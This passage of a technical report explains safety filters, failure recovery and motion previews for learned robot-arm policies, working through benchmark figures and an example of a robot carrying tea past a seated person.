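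minimise ½‖u − u_policy‖², subject to: rate of change of h under u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can often solve in a few milliseconds. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For a case in one dimension, suppose the hand is 0.65 metres from the head and moving straight towards it, so the clearance h is 0.15 metres. The gain is 2 per second. While the head stays still, h falls at the hand's approach speed v, so the condition becomes:

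−v ≥ −2 × 0.15, which means v ≤ 0.30 m/s

If the policy commands 0.50 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.30. When 5 centimetres of clearance remain, the filter allows only 0.10. The hand keeps slowing and in theory never reaches the limit. With a gain of 10, the filter would not reduce the same commanded speed until the clearance had shrunk to 5 centimetres.

In three dimensions, this filter removes only the excess speed towards the head. A hand that approaches at an angle keeps its sideways motion and slides around the limit, but one that heads straight for the limit has no sideways motion, so it slows almost to a stop in front of it.

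Ames and colleagues prove that if the robot starts in the safe set and its commands always meet the condition, h never drops below zero. The proof requires that h be smooth and have a nonzero slope where h equals zero, and that the commands not jump as the state changes. A command that meets the condition must also exist in every state, which is part of the definition of a CBF.

### SafeLIBERO and the filters tested on it

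*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AEGIS, an early filter of this kind for VLA models, and SafeLIBERO, the benchmark that several later filters use. SafeLIBERO takes 16 tasks from LIBERO and adds household objects as obstacles. Each task has two levels, with the obstacle near the object the robot has to pick up in the first and blocking the robot's path in the second. Each of the 32 scenes has 50 random layouts, which makes 1,600 runs.

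A collision doesn't end a run, so the robot can knock over a wine bottle and still succeed. The released code counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than about a millimetre, but most collisions move it much farther. When Agarwal ran π0.5 on the benchmark without a filter, the median obstacle moved nearly 15 centimetres.

AEGIS works in four steps:

1. At the start of a run, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
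2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface.
3. A program fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the points. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.
4. During the run, h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the quadratic program corrects the policy's commands.

In the main test, which let the policy move the gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%. AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, so it can't track one that moves.

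*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that tracks every object throughout the run. The filter has to exempt the object the robot is supposed to pick up, and it treats everything else as an obstacle. It identifies the exempt object from the policy's internal activity. In π0.5, one small component reliably concentrates on whatever the policy is reaching for. In SafeLIBERO runs with added moving obstacles, the robot collided in 27% of runs on average with this filter, compared with 71% with a filter that was given the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it.

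Both of these filters protect only the gripper. Agarwal's filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids but leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. It follows a moving obstacle by tracking a patch of pixels, updating every quarter of a second.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The program divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation to get h, a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in free space. With one-centimetre cells throughout the workspace, each update took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow for moving obstacles. Using a coarse grid with a finer one around the task cut this to 8.5 milliseconds.

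Including the held object matters for an errand like the one with the mug. It raised the share of runs in which VLPSA avoided collisions from 76.7% to 91.2%.

| Filter | What it protects | How it locates obstacles | Time per step | Runs without a collision, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues, December 2025 | Gripper, from one object | Cameras, once at the start | 0.4 ms | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
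| Attention-guided, Park and colleagues, June 2026 | Gripper, from all objects except the target | Cameras, every step | 49 ms, including perception | 23.8% → 73.1% (moving obstacles) | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| VLPSA, Wilkinson and colleagues, September 2026 | Whole arm and held object, from everything in its map | Map of occupied space, updated continually | 8.5 ms | 23.1% → 91.2% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Multi-link, Agarwal, September 2026 | Gripper, wrist and forearm, from one object | Cameras at the start, then tracking | 2 ms, plus 3 ms per tracking update | 34.4% → 72.7% (moving obstacles) | 62.9% → 61.4% |

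The rows aren't directly comparable, because the teams used different obstacles, control rates and definitions of a collision. Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran AEGIS under their own rules, and it avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs and completed 68.1% of tasks. In that comparison, VLPSA had about a third as many collisions but finished fewer tasks. The two filters completed the task without a collision about equally often, in 54.4% of runs for AEGIS and 52.1% for VLPSA.

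VLPSA and Agarwal's filter have also run on real arms. In Agarwal's trial, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues had a person and a ball repeatedly enter the workspace while the robot moved a banana to a bowl. In the run they describe, h stayed positive throughout. Their setup used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around a fixed arm, far more sensors than most homes would have.

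### Filtering inside action generation

A filter that corrects one command at a time may not react until the arm is close to an obstacle. But many policies, like Pixel's, refine each chunk in several steps, so a program can check the predicted path while the policy is still forming it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) does this with π0.5. After each of the policy's ten refinement steps, a program predicts where the next ten actions would take the gripper. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the program makes the smallest correction that fixes it and returns the corrected chunk to the policy, which can adapt the rest of the chunk to the detour as it continues refining.

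On SafeLIBERO, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and completed the task in 81.6%. The paper compares these figures with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS, but the new method had an advantage because it got obstacle positions straight from the simulator. The AEGIS figures match those that Hu and colleagues published for a system that had to find the obstacles with cameras. The largest gain was on the long tasks, where success rose from 43.8% to 76.8%. Better information about obstacles probably doesn't explain all of that gain, since AEGIS already avoided them in about 80% of the long runs.

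In *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, Sinaei, Wu and Ebeigbe (2026) combine the limits for every step of a chunk into one smooth barrier. They tested it in more than 150 trials on a small real arm, with forbidden regions such as the space beyond a flat plane just above the table.

| Version | Trials that stayed out of the forbidden region | Task success |
|---|---|---|
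| π0 without a filter | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Filter on the finished output | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Barrier inside action generation | 100% | 77.4% |

The unfiltered policy could succeed so often because entering a forbidden region did no harm in itself. The formal guarantee covers the chunk at the time the policy generates it. If the sitter leans forward after that, the chunk may no longer be safe.

### Separation rules as a barrier

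A barrier can also encode a rule from a safety standard. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) did this for speed and separation monitoring. Their barrier function h is the smallest distance that would separate the robot and the person if the robot braked now, minus a required 25 centimetres. They predict this distance using the person's measured speed and acceleration.

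Using a person's measured motion can greatly reduce the separation a robot needs. Their robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. When it approaches someone at 0.5 metres per second, it needs about 94 centimetres of separation if the rule assumes that the person is walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, but about 38 centimetres if sensors show that the person is standing still.

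The researchers compared three controllers on a 15,000-second simulated pick-and-place job with recorded human movements. The robot followed a fixed path, without a learned policy.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, which slows or stops the robot on its path | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier filter that may leave the path freely | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier filter that adjusts speed and stays within a narrow tube around the path | 789 | 92.9% |

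The second controller was the most productive, but its detours took the arm into the operator's workspace. Its barrier constrained only the arm's distance from the person, so nothing kept the arm near its intended path.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee first requires accurate perception. Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that AEGIS picks the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. In practice, AEGIS discards the outermost 20% of the measured points to remove noise, which can make the obstacle seem smaller than it is. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors like these. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's filter guarded the wrong object because the vision-language model had given the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name.

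Small errors in position can also make a filter much less effective. When an obstacle moved 5 centimetres after Agarwal's filter had fixed the obstacle's position, the filter kept only 27.6% of its benefit. A sitter can easily move a hand that far while the robot is reaching for the shelf.

The filter also needs a good model of how the robot will respond. AEGIS and the filter from Park and colleagues adjust the gripper's motion, and a separate controller then works out the joint movements. Pixel has a similar arrangement, so a filter on its hand targets could keep the mug away from the sitter's head while the whole-body controller swung an elbow towards it. VLPSA avoids part of this problem by setting the joint speeds directly, but its guarantee still depends on the motors following them closely.

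The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, so the guarantee can fail if the filter runs too slowly. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that ran once a second would allow a speed of 0.30 metres per second. At that speed, the hand would travel 30 centimetres before the next check, twice the available clearance. Filters therefore have to run much faster than the planner or the policy. On its real arm, VLPSA queried the policy 10 times a second and ran the filter 150 times a second.

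A filter that assumes the head is still can also fail when the sitter moves. Suppose the sitter leans forward at 0.5 metres per second when the clearance is 15 centimetres. The hand crosses the limit in about a quarter of a second, even though the filter keeps slowing it. The filter then makes the hand retreat, but if the sitter kept moving at the same speed, the hand would end up as much as 25 centimetres inside the limit, which is the head's speed divided by the gain.

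*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, with disturbances, the guarantee holds for a relaxed version of the safe set, so a robot can cross the original limit by some amount. For the head, a half-metre limit leaves room for that error, but a 10-centimetre limit would not.

Finally, there has to be a command that meets every limit and that the robot can carry out. If the sitter leans towards an arm that already has the wall behind it, there may be none. The filters handle this situation very differently:

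- Park and colleagues' filter triggers an emergency stop.
- Parma and colleagues' tube-based controller brakes as hard as the motors allow.
- Agarwal's filter logs the problem and executes the policy's original command.

In the third case, the protection disappears when the filter can't find a safe command. Agarwal acknowledges this, describing the drop in collisions as an empirical result, with no guarantee for moving obstacles. Braking is usually better, but a sudden stop could spill hot tea from a full mug, and braking doesn't guarantee separation either. In Parma and colleagues' test on a real robot, h became negative when a person moved quickly towards the arm, and for short periods the arm kept moving towards the person because it couldn't reverse at once.

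### What the guarantee leaves out

Even if all these conditions hold, a collision filter guarantees only that certain parts of the robot stay out of certain regions. The robot still has to touch the mug and the shelf, so the filter must make exceptions for them. VLPSA's real-world version clears the space around the pickup and placement targets from its map. If the sitter's fingers are on the mug's handle, they could disappear from the map too. The barrier also doesn't limit how hard the gripper squeezes once contact is allowed.

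The filter also does not check whether the robot is doing the approved task. If a policy ignores the word "mug" and reaches for the glass beside it, a filter that protects only one named obstacle will probably allow the motion. Park and colleagues' filter would make this mistake easier, because it does not treat the object the policy is reaching for as an obstacle. When the target is unclear, their filter treats every object as an obstacle, but when the policy is clearly reaching for one object, the filter would allow it even if that object is the wrong one.

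A motion can also be unsafe even when the robot keeps an acceptable distance from everything around it. VLPSA treats a held mug as a solid extension of the arm, so it can keep the mug from hitting the chair but still let the tea pour out. A designer could add a barrier for tilt, such as h = 15° − the mug's current tilt, and the same mathematics would apply. But each added limit makes it more likely that no command will satisfy them all. For example, the robot might need to tip the mug past 15° to get its arm away from the sitter's head.

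### How the filter changes the motion

A filter makes the executed motion differ more from what the policy produced. In Agarwal's tests, the filter altered about a quarter of all commands. At that rate, a 30-second mug errand with 20 commands a second would have about 150 altered commands, and none of those changes would appear in the approved plan.

A safety filter may cause the robot to stall. If the policy keeps pushing towards a blocked region and the filter keeps removing that motion, the arm can stay in place until time runs out. In Agarwal's system, the policy receives no information about the corrections within the current chunk. On the standard SafeLIBERO scenes, the share of runs that avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% without protection to 21.9% with the multi-link filter. The figures from Wilkinson and colleagues imply a larger increase with VLPSA,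 from 4.8% to 39.1%. On tasks that involve picking up different objects, VLPSA lowered overall success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some failures occurred when the policy tried to pick up an object the filter prevented it from touching.

A stall is often better than a collision, but it can still do harm when the robot is holding hot tea beside a seated person, who can't know how long the arm will stay there.

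The filter can also push the robot into positions that the policy rarely encountered in training, which Hu and colleagues call "safety-induced distribution shift". After AEGIS lifted the gripper over an obstacle, for example, the policy sometimes behaved erratically from the unusual height and never returned to the task. Long tasks give this problem more chances to occur. When the policy controlled rotation as well as position, AEGIS lowered success on the long tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%, although it raised average success across all four suites. Park and colleagues' filter also lowered success on the long tasks at every level, in one case from 63.5% to 45.5%.

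Sometimes the robot completes the task by a route that neither the approver nor the policy chose. The quadratic program finds the command numerically closest to the policy's, which isn't necessarily the one a person would find most acceptable. With a barrier around the sitter's head, the smallest correction might lower the mug so that it passes over the sitter's lap. This motion would satisfy the filter's constraints because the lap has no barrier.

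Several methods try to limit these departures. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that can brake the robot but keeps it on the path the policy generated, so that it stays close to situations from its training. The paper reports up to 68% better task success than with reactive methods such as CBFs. Parma and colleagues' tube is a looser version of the same idea. Both methods make the path more predictable, but a robot that can only brake can't move aside when the sitter leans into its path.

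Training can also prepare the policy for the filter. Hu and colleagues recommend training data that covers the positions a filter is likely to put the robot in, and *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes diverse demonstrations for robots that will run with a filter.

### Why a filter can raise task success

Some filters also help the robot finish its task. AEGIS raised average success on SafeLIBERO from 50.9% to 68.1%, and Park and colleagues' filter raised it from 56.4% to 69.3% on the scenes with stationary obstacles. Collisions often ruin a task, for instance when a fallen carton hides the object the robot needs, so preventing them can save more runs than the filter's corrections cause to fail.

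The gain from the filter probably depends on how cluttered the room is. Every SafeLIBERO scene has an obstacle in the robot's way, and the policy's training included few such scenes. In a tidy kitchen, the filter would have fewer collisions to prevent, though it would also intervene less often. With moving obstacles, neither Agarwal's filter nor Park and colleagues' clearly changed average success.

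Success on SafeLIBERO also depends only on where the objects end up, so a higher score doesn't show that the motion stayed closer to what a person would have expected. A policy's record without a filter doesn't show this either. Anyone who relies on a filter should repeat the tests of the displayed plan with the filter on, and record how often it intervenes, where it sends the arm and how long the robot stalls.

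## What does a learned policy do when a step fails?

When the robot's gripper closes beside the mug, the policy usually tries again without a programmed retry. It receives new camera images and generates another chunk of actions, which might be the same grasp, a push that moves the mug within easier reach, or a reach with the other arm. The approved step on the screen remains "put the mug on the shelf" whichever of these the policy generates.

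### How policies learn to recover

Human demonstrations are the most direct source of recovery behavior. People miss, regrasp and nudge things into place, and a policy trained on the recordings can learn to do the same. Kshitiz and colleagues added such moments on purpose by disrupting the person operating their robot. Other developers use versions of DAgger, a method in which a person takes over when the policy gets into trouble and the correction becomes training data. Without such efforts, the recordings contain little recovery. As Landeg and Tambe (2026) point out in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so a policy that drops something can end up in a situation its training barely covered.

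Recovery can also come from reinforcement learning. Training that rewards successful runs strengthens whatever actions led to success, including a third attempt or a shove. Many reward schemes also subtract a little for every step before the task is complete, so a hard push that frees a stuck object quickly scores better than a gentle one that takes longer, unless the designers also penalise force. Stopping to ask a person earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.

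Broad pretraining seems to produce the most inventive recoveries. The clearest case is GEN-1, a robot model that the Californian company Generalist introduced in April 2026. Generalist pretrained it without robot data, on recordings from cheap wearable devices worn by people doing everyday activities. The company's dataset now exceeds half a million hours. Generalist then adapted the model to each task using about an hour of robot data, reinforcement learning and human guidance.

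In one task, the robot sorts car parts into kits. If a washer is knocked out of position in the gripper, the robot may set it down and grasp it again, push it partway into a slot to shift its grip, or use its other hand. Generalist describes these behaviours as "well outside the training distribution", but doesn't report how often each one occurs or fails. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, Generalist's later post about the model's successor, adds that the company used no training objective to encourage improvisation. In the Chinese news report *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, Li (2026) attributes the newer model's untaught actions to the repetitions, mistakes and recoveries that occur naturally in human recordings. If that is right, people unintentionally demonstrated recovery, though not with washers.

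The policy could try versions of all three washer recoveries with the mug. It could set the mug down and regrasp it, as most people would, or brace it against the edge of the shelf or the arm of the sitter's chair. It could also bring in the other hand, which would put a second robot arm in the space beside the sitter.

Generalist's models also shake bags to settle the contents, rearrange misplaced items and reach for falling objects. The company warns that these physical actions have real consequences. It writes that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do, and calls emergent behaviour "at times a liability". For example, a fast reach that is harmless when a washer falls might put the robot's arm in the sitter's lap when a mug falls.

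The company reports that GEN-1 averages 99% success on tasks where its predecessor reached 64%. These rates don't show how often the policy recovered from a failed step, because a successful run with three regrasps counts the same as one with none.

### How often policies recover

Two benchmarks from September 2026 test recovery separately from ordinary success. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,000 moments when a simulated run had gone wrong, for example because the robot had lost its grip or approached the wrong object. Half come from LIBERO and half from RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. The software replays the recorded actions up to each moment, then lets the policy under test continue with the original instruction.

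Success in ordinary runs was a poor guide to how well a policy recovered from failure. On LIBERO, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of ordinary runs but recovered in only 48.00% of the test cases. π0.5 succeeded in fewer ordinary runs, 94.17%, but recovered in 64.40% of the test cases, the highest recovery rate of the six policies. These recovery rates depend on how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only moments from which four reference policies together recovered in 10% to 90% of attempts, and they excluded failed runs with irreversible damage, which would rule out a case like a spilled mug of tea.

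On RoboTwin, policies recovered from their own failures in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best alternative policy recovered from the same failures in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap arises because the researchers picked moments after which the original policy had failed. Still, most of these situations were recoverable, and the policy that had just failed was a poor choice for the next attempt. Most robots have no other policy available.

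*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,178 failures by what the robot has to do next and tests six policies across four groups of tasks. The last column gives the best policy's success rate in each group, from hardest to easiest.

| Level | What recovery requires | Equivalent with the mug | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the failed action | The gripper missed, and the mug hasn't moved | 39.4% to 56.9% |
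| 2 | Adapt the action | The mug has turned, and the handle faces the wall | 13.2% to 41.9% |
| 3 | Restore the object first | The mug lies on its side | 8.9% to 35.2% |
| 4 | Clear or restore something else first | A vase has slid in front of the mug | 0.0% to 12.4% |

Many failures came from policies that didn't check the result of their last action. In one run, the robot missed a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate as if it were carrying the bowl. In another, a bowl blocked the robot's way to a wine bottle. The robot needed to move the bowl aside but kept reaching for the bottle and hitting the bowl, which made the scene harder to fix. Liu and colleagues found that performance kept falling after the initial failure, probably because repeated attempts pushed the scene further from anything in the training data.

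Training on 3,184 additional human demonstrations of recovery raised one policy's recovery rate only slightly, from 20.8% to 25.4%, while its success in ordinary runs went from 97.1% to 96.6%. The policy may have learned how to act after a failure without learning to notice its own failures. Shortening the chunks of actions that a policy executes between fresh observations helped more consistently. Recovery got worse as chunks grew from 4 to 32 actions, or from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds of motion.

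### Systems that make recovery explicit

Some developers add a separate procedure for failed steps. Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack uses a small network that reads the policy's internal activity and predicts whether the run will fail. If failure looks likely, the arm retraces its recent motion and the unchanged policy tries again. On LIBERO's long tasks, Backtrack cut three policies' failures by 19% to 48%. Doubling the time limit without Backtrack raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

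Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, short for Failure-Aware Retry, change the policy between attempts. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting pose while the objects stay where they ended up. The software then prepares the next attempt:

1. It uses a learned estimate of progress to find the actions that made success less likely.
2. It draws alternative actions from the policy and selects the ones the estimate rates highest.
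3. It retrains the policy for ten steps, which takes a few seconds, to favour those alternatives.
4. It adds small random changes to the motion, so that the robot tries something new.

In one trial, the gripper pushed a can away on contact. After the update, it grasped the can on the second attempt. Hao and colleagues tested the method on policies trained for single tasks, not on VLA models. They acknowledge that making exploration safe during recovery needs more work.

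*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each recovery a plain-language name, such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model monitors the task, decides when to intervene and picks a recovery instruction. If the robot has already learned that recovery, a second policy carries it out within a fixed time. The monitor then compares the scene with images from the start of the task. If the scene is workable again, the arm returns to its home pose and the task policy starts a new attempt. If the robot hasn't learned a suitable recovery, or the recovery fails, a person takes over and their demonstration becomes training data.

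For four tasks with two-armed robots, a coding agent developed 25 such skills in simulated copies of the workstations, and learned policies carried out recoveries on the real robots. One skill uses both arms to slide a loose tray back into a pencil box. On one task, people had to take over in seven of the first eight episodes but in none of the seven episodes in the fourth round of training. The samples are small, but they show how a policy can gradually learn from human corrections to recover on its own.

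*FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts a planner, a monitor and a recovery agent above the existing controller of a Unitree G1 humanoid. For each step, the planner writes down what must be true beforehand and what counts as success or failure. About once a second, the monitor compares the current images and contact data with those from the start of the step. If it detects a failure, it stops the robot, and the recovery agent chooses another skill from the planner's library or repeats the failed one with different settings.

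In 100 simulated trials with a person operating the robot, the monitor caught 48 of 50 failures and wrongly rejected 4 of 50 good runs. In three of those four, the robot's hands had come close to a box without touching it. Periasami and colleagues have not yet evaluated the complete recovery loop. The monitor received exact contact information from the simulator, which a real robot would have to measure.

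### Why recovery strains an approval

The person who approved the mug errand was probably picturing an upright mug on a clear counter. After a failed grasp, the approved step is still the same, but the mug may be lying on its side at the edge, with tea running towards the sitter. FAR also changes the policy, so the second attempt comes from a network that didn't exist when the person approved the plan and that nobody has tested.

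Recovery may also involve objects that aren't in the plan. To reach a mug behind a vase, the robot has to move the vase, but whoever approved a step about the mug had no reason to think about the vase. A safety filter that treats the vase as an obstacle would also block the contact needed to move it. Whether such a recovery needs a new approval is a separate question.

Each retry also adds a chance of harm, and is probably riskier than the first attempt because something has already gone wrong. If the mug has jammed against the shelf, each retry may push on the mug again, and the random changes in FAR could make one push stronger than the last.

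### Retry limits, named recoveries and stopping to ask

A developer can limit recovery by capping the number of attempts, allowing only recoveries with approved names, or having the robot stop and ask. This table shows how often robots finished the task under different rules. The FAR figures are averages over six simulated tasks, and the Recova figures cover 80 trials on real robots, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

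| Response to failure | Tasks completed | What a person could know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| FAR study: one attempt only | 47.0% | The robot won't start again |
| FAR study: up to five attempts with the same policy | 59.1% | The maximum number of attempts |
| FAR study: up to five attempts, with the policy retrained after each failure | 63.4% | The maximum number, but not which policy will make them |
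| Recova: task policy alone, after training on human corrections | 77.5% | No separate recovery will run |
| Recova: the same policy with named recoveries | 87.5% | The name of each recovery |

A cap on attempts is easy to understand and enforce, and lowering it may reduce the number of completed tasks by less than one might expect. If the five attempts in Hao and colleagues' tests had been independent, the first-attempt success rates would imply that about 95% of trials eventually succeeded. Only 59.1% did, because the policy kept making the same mistake. About 41 of every 100 trials failed all five attempts, so the unchanged policy made roughly 176 extra attempts to complete 12 more tasks, or about 15 for each task gained. With retraining, the figure was about 10. Hao and colleagues found that each further attempt helps less, so a cap of two or three would keep much of the gain. On a real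 arm, FAR with a cap of three completed 11.7 percentage points more trials than a single attempt did.

A cap on attempts doesn't limit what the robot does within each one, and whoever sets the cap also has to define an attempt. FAR and Recova return the arm to a set pose before each new try, which makes attempts easy to count, but a policy like Pixel's can close and reopen its gripper several times during what its software counts as one run of a skill.

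Named recoveries give the approver more control. A person could read the six or seven recoveries for a task in a minute and delete any that seem unwise near a seated guest. In Recova's trials, named recoveries raised the number of successes from 62 to 70 out of 80, though some of that difference could be chance. However, someone has to develop and test each skill, and a person still has to handle any failure that doesn't match one of them. Like a plan step, a name such as "push the stuck ring down" also doesn't specify how much force the robot will use.

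Stopping to ask gives the person the most control, and its cost depends on how often the robot stops without need. Landeg and Tambe give a simple formula for any kind of intervention:

change in success rate = c × F − b × S

Here F and S are the shares of runs that would fail and succeed without intervention, c is the fraction of failures the intervention rescues, and b is the fraction of successes it spoils. On one group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 already succeeded about 124 times for every failure, so an intervention that spoiled 1% of the successes would lower the success rate even if it rescued every failure.

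A false alarm that makes the robot question the user usually only delays a good run, but false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a monitor with the error rates from FRAMES watched π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks, where the policy succeeds in 94.7% of runs. In 1,000 runs, it would stop the robot for about 51 real failures and 76 good runs, so about 60% of the questions would be unnecessary. That share grows as the policy improves, unless the monitor improves too. A person who gets such questions several times a day may start saying yes without looking.

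### When stopping is the more dangerous choice

Stopping is usually safe while the gripper is empty and the mug is standing on the counter, but it can be dangerous once the robot has a partial grip on the mug. Suppose the robot has lifted the mug by its rim and is holding it above a seated person's knees when it begins to slip and tilt. If the arm freezes, tea keeps pouring onto the person best placed to help, and the mug may fall before anyone can answer a question from the robot.

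In that position, the robot should probably keep moving. It could level the mug, move it away from the sitter, lower it onto the nearest clear surface and only then ask for help. A developer could turn this into a named recovery, "set the mug down upright on the nearest clear surface", that a person approves along with the plan. The recovery would need a policy trained on slipping mugs and a sensor that detects the slip early. The monitor in FRAMES correctly identified every dropped box, but a trial counted as a drop only once the box had slipped or fallen onto the table or floor, which is too late for hot tea.

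Retracing the path isn't always safe either. Backtrack replays the gripper commands in reverse along with the arm's motion, so if the arm retreats past the point where it grasped the mug, the gripper opens. A perfect reversal would put the mug back on the counter, but the arm returns only approximately to where it was, and the method doesn't undo changes to the objects. If the mug has slipped down in the grip, it will touch the counter before the arm has finished descending, and the arm will press it against the counter. If the robot took the mug from someone's hand, there may be no counter underneath when the gripper opens.

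Freezing can also make things worse when a hand is trapped. If the arm has pinned the sitter's fingers against the shelf and then holds its position, it keeps pressing on them. It needs to yield or back away, even though nobody approved that motion.

A single response to every failure is therefore hard to defend. *ForkCast* (2026) describes a system that decides at the end of each action chunk whether to continue or use one of several predefined repairs. For example, it can change the camera view when something hides the target, or correct the arm's motion when an object has moved. For the mug, the choice would also have to depend on what the gripper is holding, how securely, and who is underneath.

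## Can a person see the motion before approving it?

Neither a plan step nor a named recovery shows the path the arm will take. Some robot software displays the motion before the arm moves, so the person in the chair can check whether the tea would pass in front of their face. This works well when a robot computes a whole path in advance and then follows it, but much less well for a learned policy, which computes its motion chunk by chunk.

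### What a preview can show

| Kind of preview | What the person would see of the mug errand | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path | A line through the air from the counter to the shelf | The elbow and forearm, and usually the tilt of the mug |
| Virtual robot in augmented reality | A life-size, see-through arm moving through the real kitchen | Slips, spills and anything else that contact would cause |
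| Physics simulation | The arm, mug and chair in a digital copy of the kitchen, including collisions | Whatever the copy gets wrong, such as how full the mug is |
| Predicted video | A generated clip of the robot carrying the mug, perhaps with the tea moving | Force, and any assurance that the real motion will match the clip |

A simple preview can fail to show how the robot will move. *EVE* (2024) describes a tool for training robots in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real room. Three early users found that a straight line didn't convey the motion, so the developers drew the gripper's exact curved path and added a replay by a see-through robot. Users have to spot any collisions in the replay themselves, because automatic checking would require a depth map of the room, which is computationally demanding for a tablet.

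Showing more of the robot can block the view of the workspace, though. In a six-person pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), a trail of see-through robot poses helped people choose safe positions but covered important parts of the workspace, so the researchers left it out of their main study. In the mug example, a line would not show the robot's elbow, but a trail of arm poses might hide the seated person.

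Walking around the preview helps with both problems. *ERUPT* (2025) describes a headset toolkit in which the user drags a virtual robot's hand to a goal and a conventional motion planner computes the path. The user can then inspect the path from any side, check its distance from obstacles, and run it on the real robot.

### How well people judge a previewed motion

Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, tested whether a preview helps people predict collisions. They asked 32 novices to judge 14 recorded motions of a Baxter robot arm above a table of stacked blocks. Half of the motions hit the blocks. Each participant used three methods:

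| What the participant saw | Motions judged correctly | Average time per motion |
|---|---|---|
| The real arm moving, with a stop button to press before a collision | 60% | Not comparable |
| A 3D view on a monitor, with no arm movement | 66% | 19.4 s |
| A trail of virtual arms over the real table, through a headset | 76% | 12.0 s |

The headset was clearly better than both the monitor and no preview, but the monitor's lead over no preview could be due to chance. Many participants found it awkward to move the monitor's virtual camera with a mouse and keyboard, whereas with the headset they could walk around the table. A preview on an ordinary screen may therefore be little better than no preview.

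Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four, compared with the half they would have misjudged by guessing. The conditions were also fairly easy, since the blocks stayed still and each preview showed a fixed motion. The display could drift by several centimetres over a long session, enough to make an arm that will brush the sitter's shoulder appear to miss it. However, participants faced no penalty for mistakes, and someone with hot tea coming towards them might look more carefully.

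In the full system, the user says "move" to approve a path or asks for another one. The planner is partly random, so a new request rarely gives the same path. After approval, the robot carries out the path that the user saw.

*Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* (Walker, Hedayati and colleagues, 2018) studied people who had to work around a robot without approving its motion. According to Wei's (2019) seminar slides on the study, sixty participants in five groups strung beads for eight minutes at workstations they shared with a drone, and had to move at least two metres away and wait whenever the drone came to their station.

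People were more efficient with three of the four displays than with no display. One drew the drone's route as lines and points, another sent an arrow ahead along the route, and the third made the drone look like a large eye that looked towards its next stop. The fourth, a radar-like view of the drone's position, did not clearly improve efficiency.

The route with points communicated the drone's movements best. It included timers for each arrival and departure, and small spheres that moved along the lines at the speed the drone would fly. A static line for the mug errand would look the same whether the robot carried the mug slowly or quickly, so a preview for an approver should also show speed. In VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a reprinted interview, co-author Daniel Szafir describes two designs that failed in pilot tests. Virtual walls around the route cluttered the view,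 and a path drawn on the floor didn't show the drone's height. Height matters in the mug errand too, because it determines whether the tea passes over the sitter's lap or past their face.

Newer work uses phones as well as headsets. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports a 2026 study with 58 participants, in which a smartphone showed a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones over the real surroundings. Participants became significantly better at anticipating the robot's behaviour and identifying hazards.

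*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026) compares a headset with a mobile interface, using a method that would suit the mug errand. Three times during a trial, a headset blocks the participant's view and displays questions, such as whether the robot could collide with them if they stayed still. That question is closer to what a sitter needs to know than whether an arm will hit some blocks.

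### Why a learned policy is harder to preview

A policy like Pixel's computes each chunk from new camera images, so only the first chunk exists when the errand begins. A preview of that chunk would show the hand starting towards the mug, but it wouldn't show the hand carrying the mug past the chair.

The robot could stop after every chunk and show the next one. People using Rosen and colleagues' headset averaged 12 seconds per judgement, and at that rate a 30-second errand would take six minutes to review. The robot would hold hot tea in the air for much of that time, and the sitter could move during any pause.

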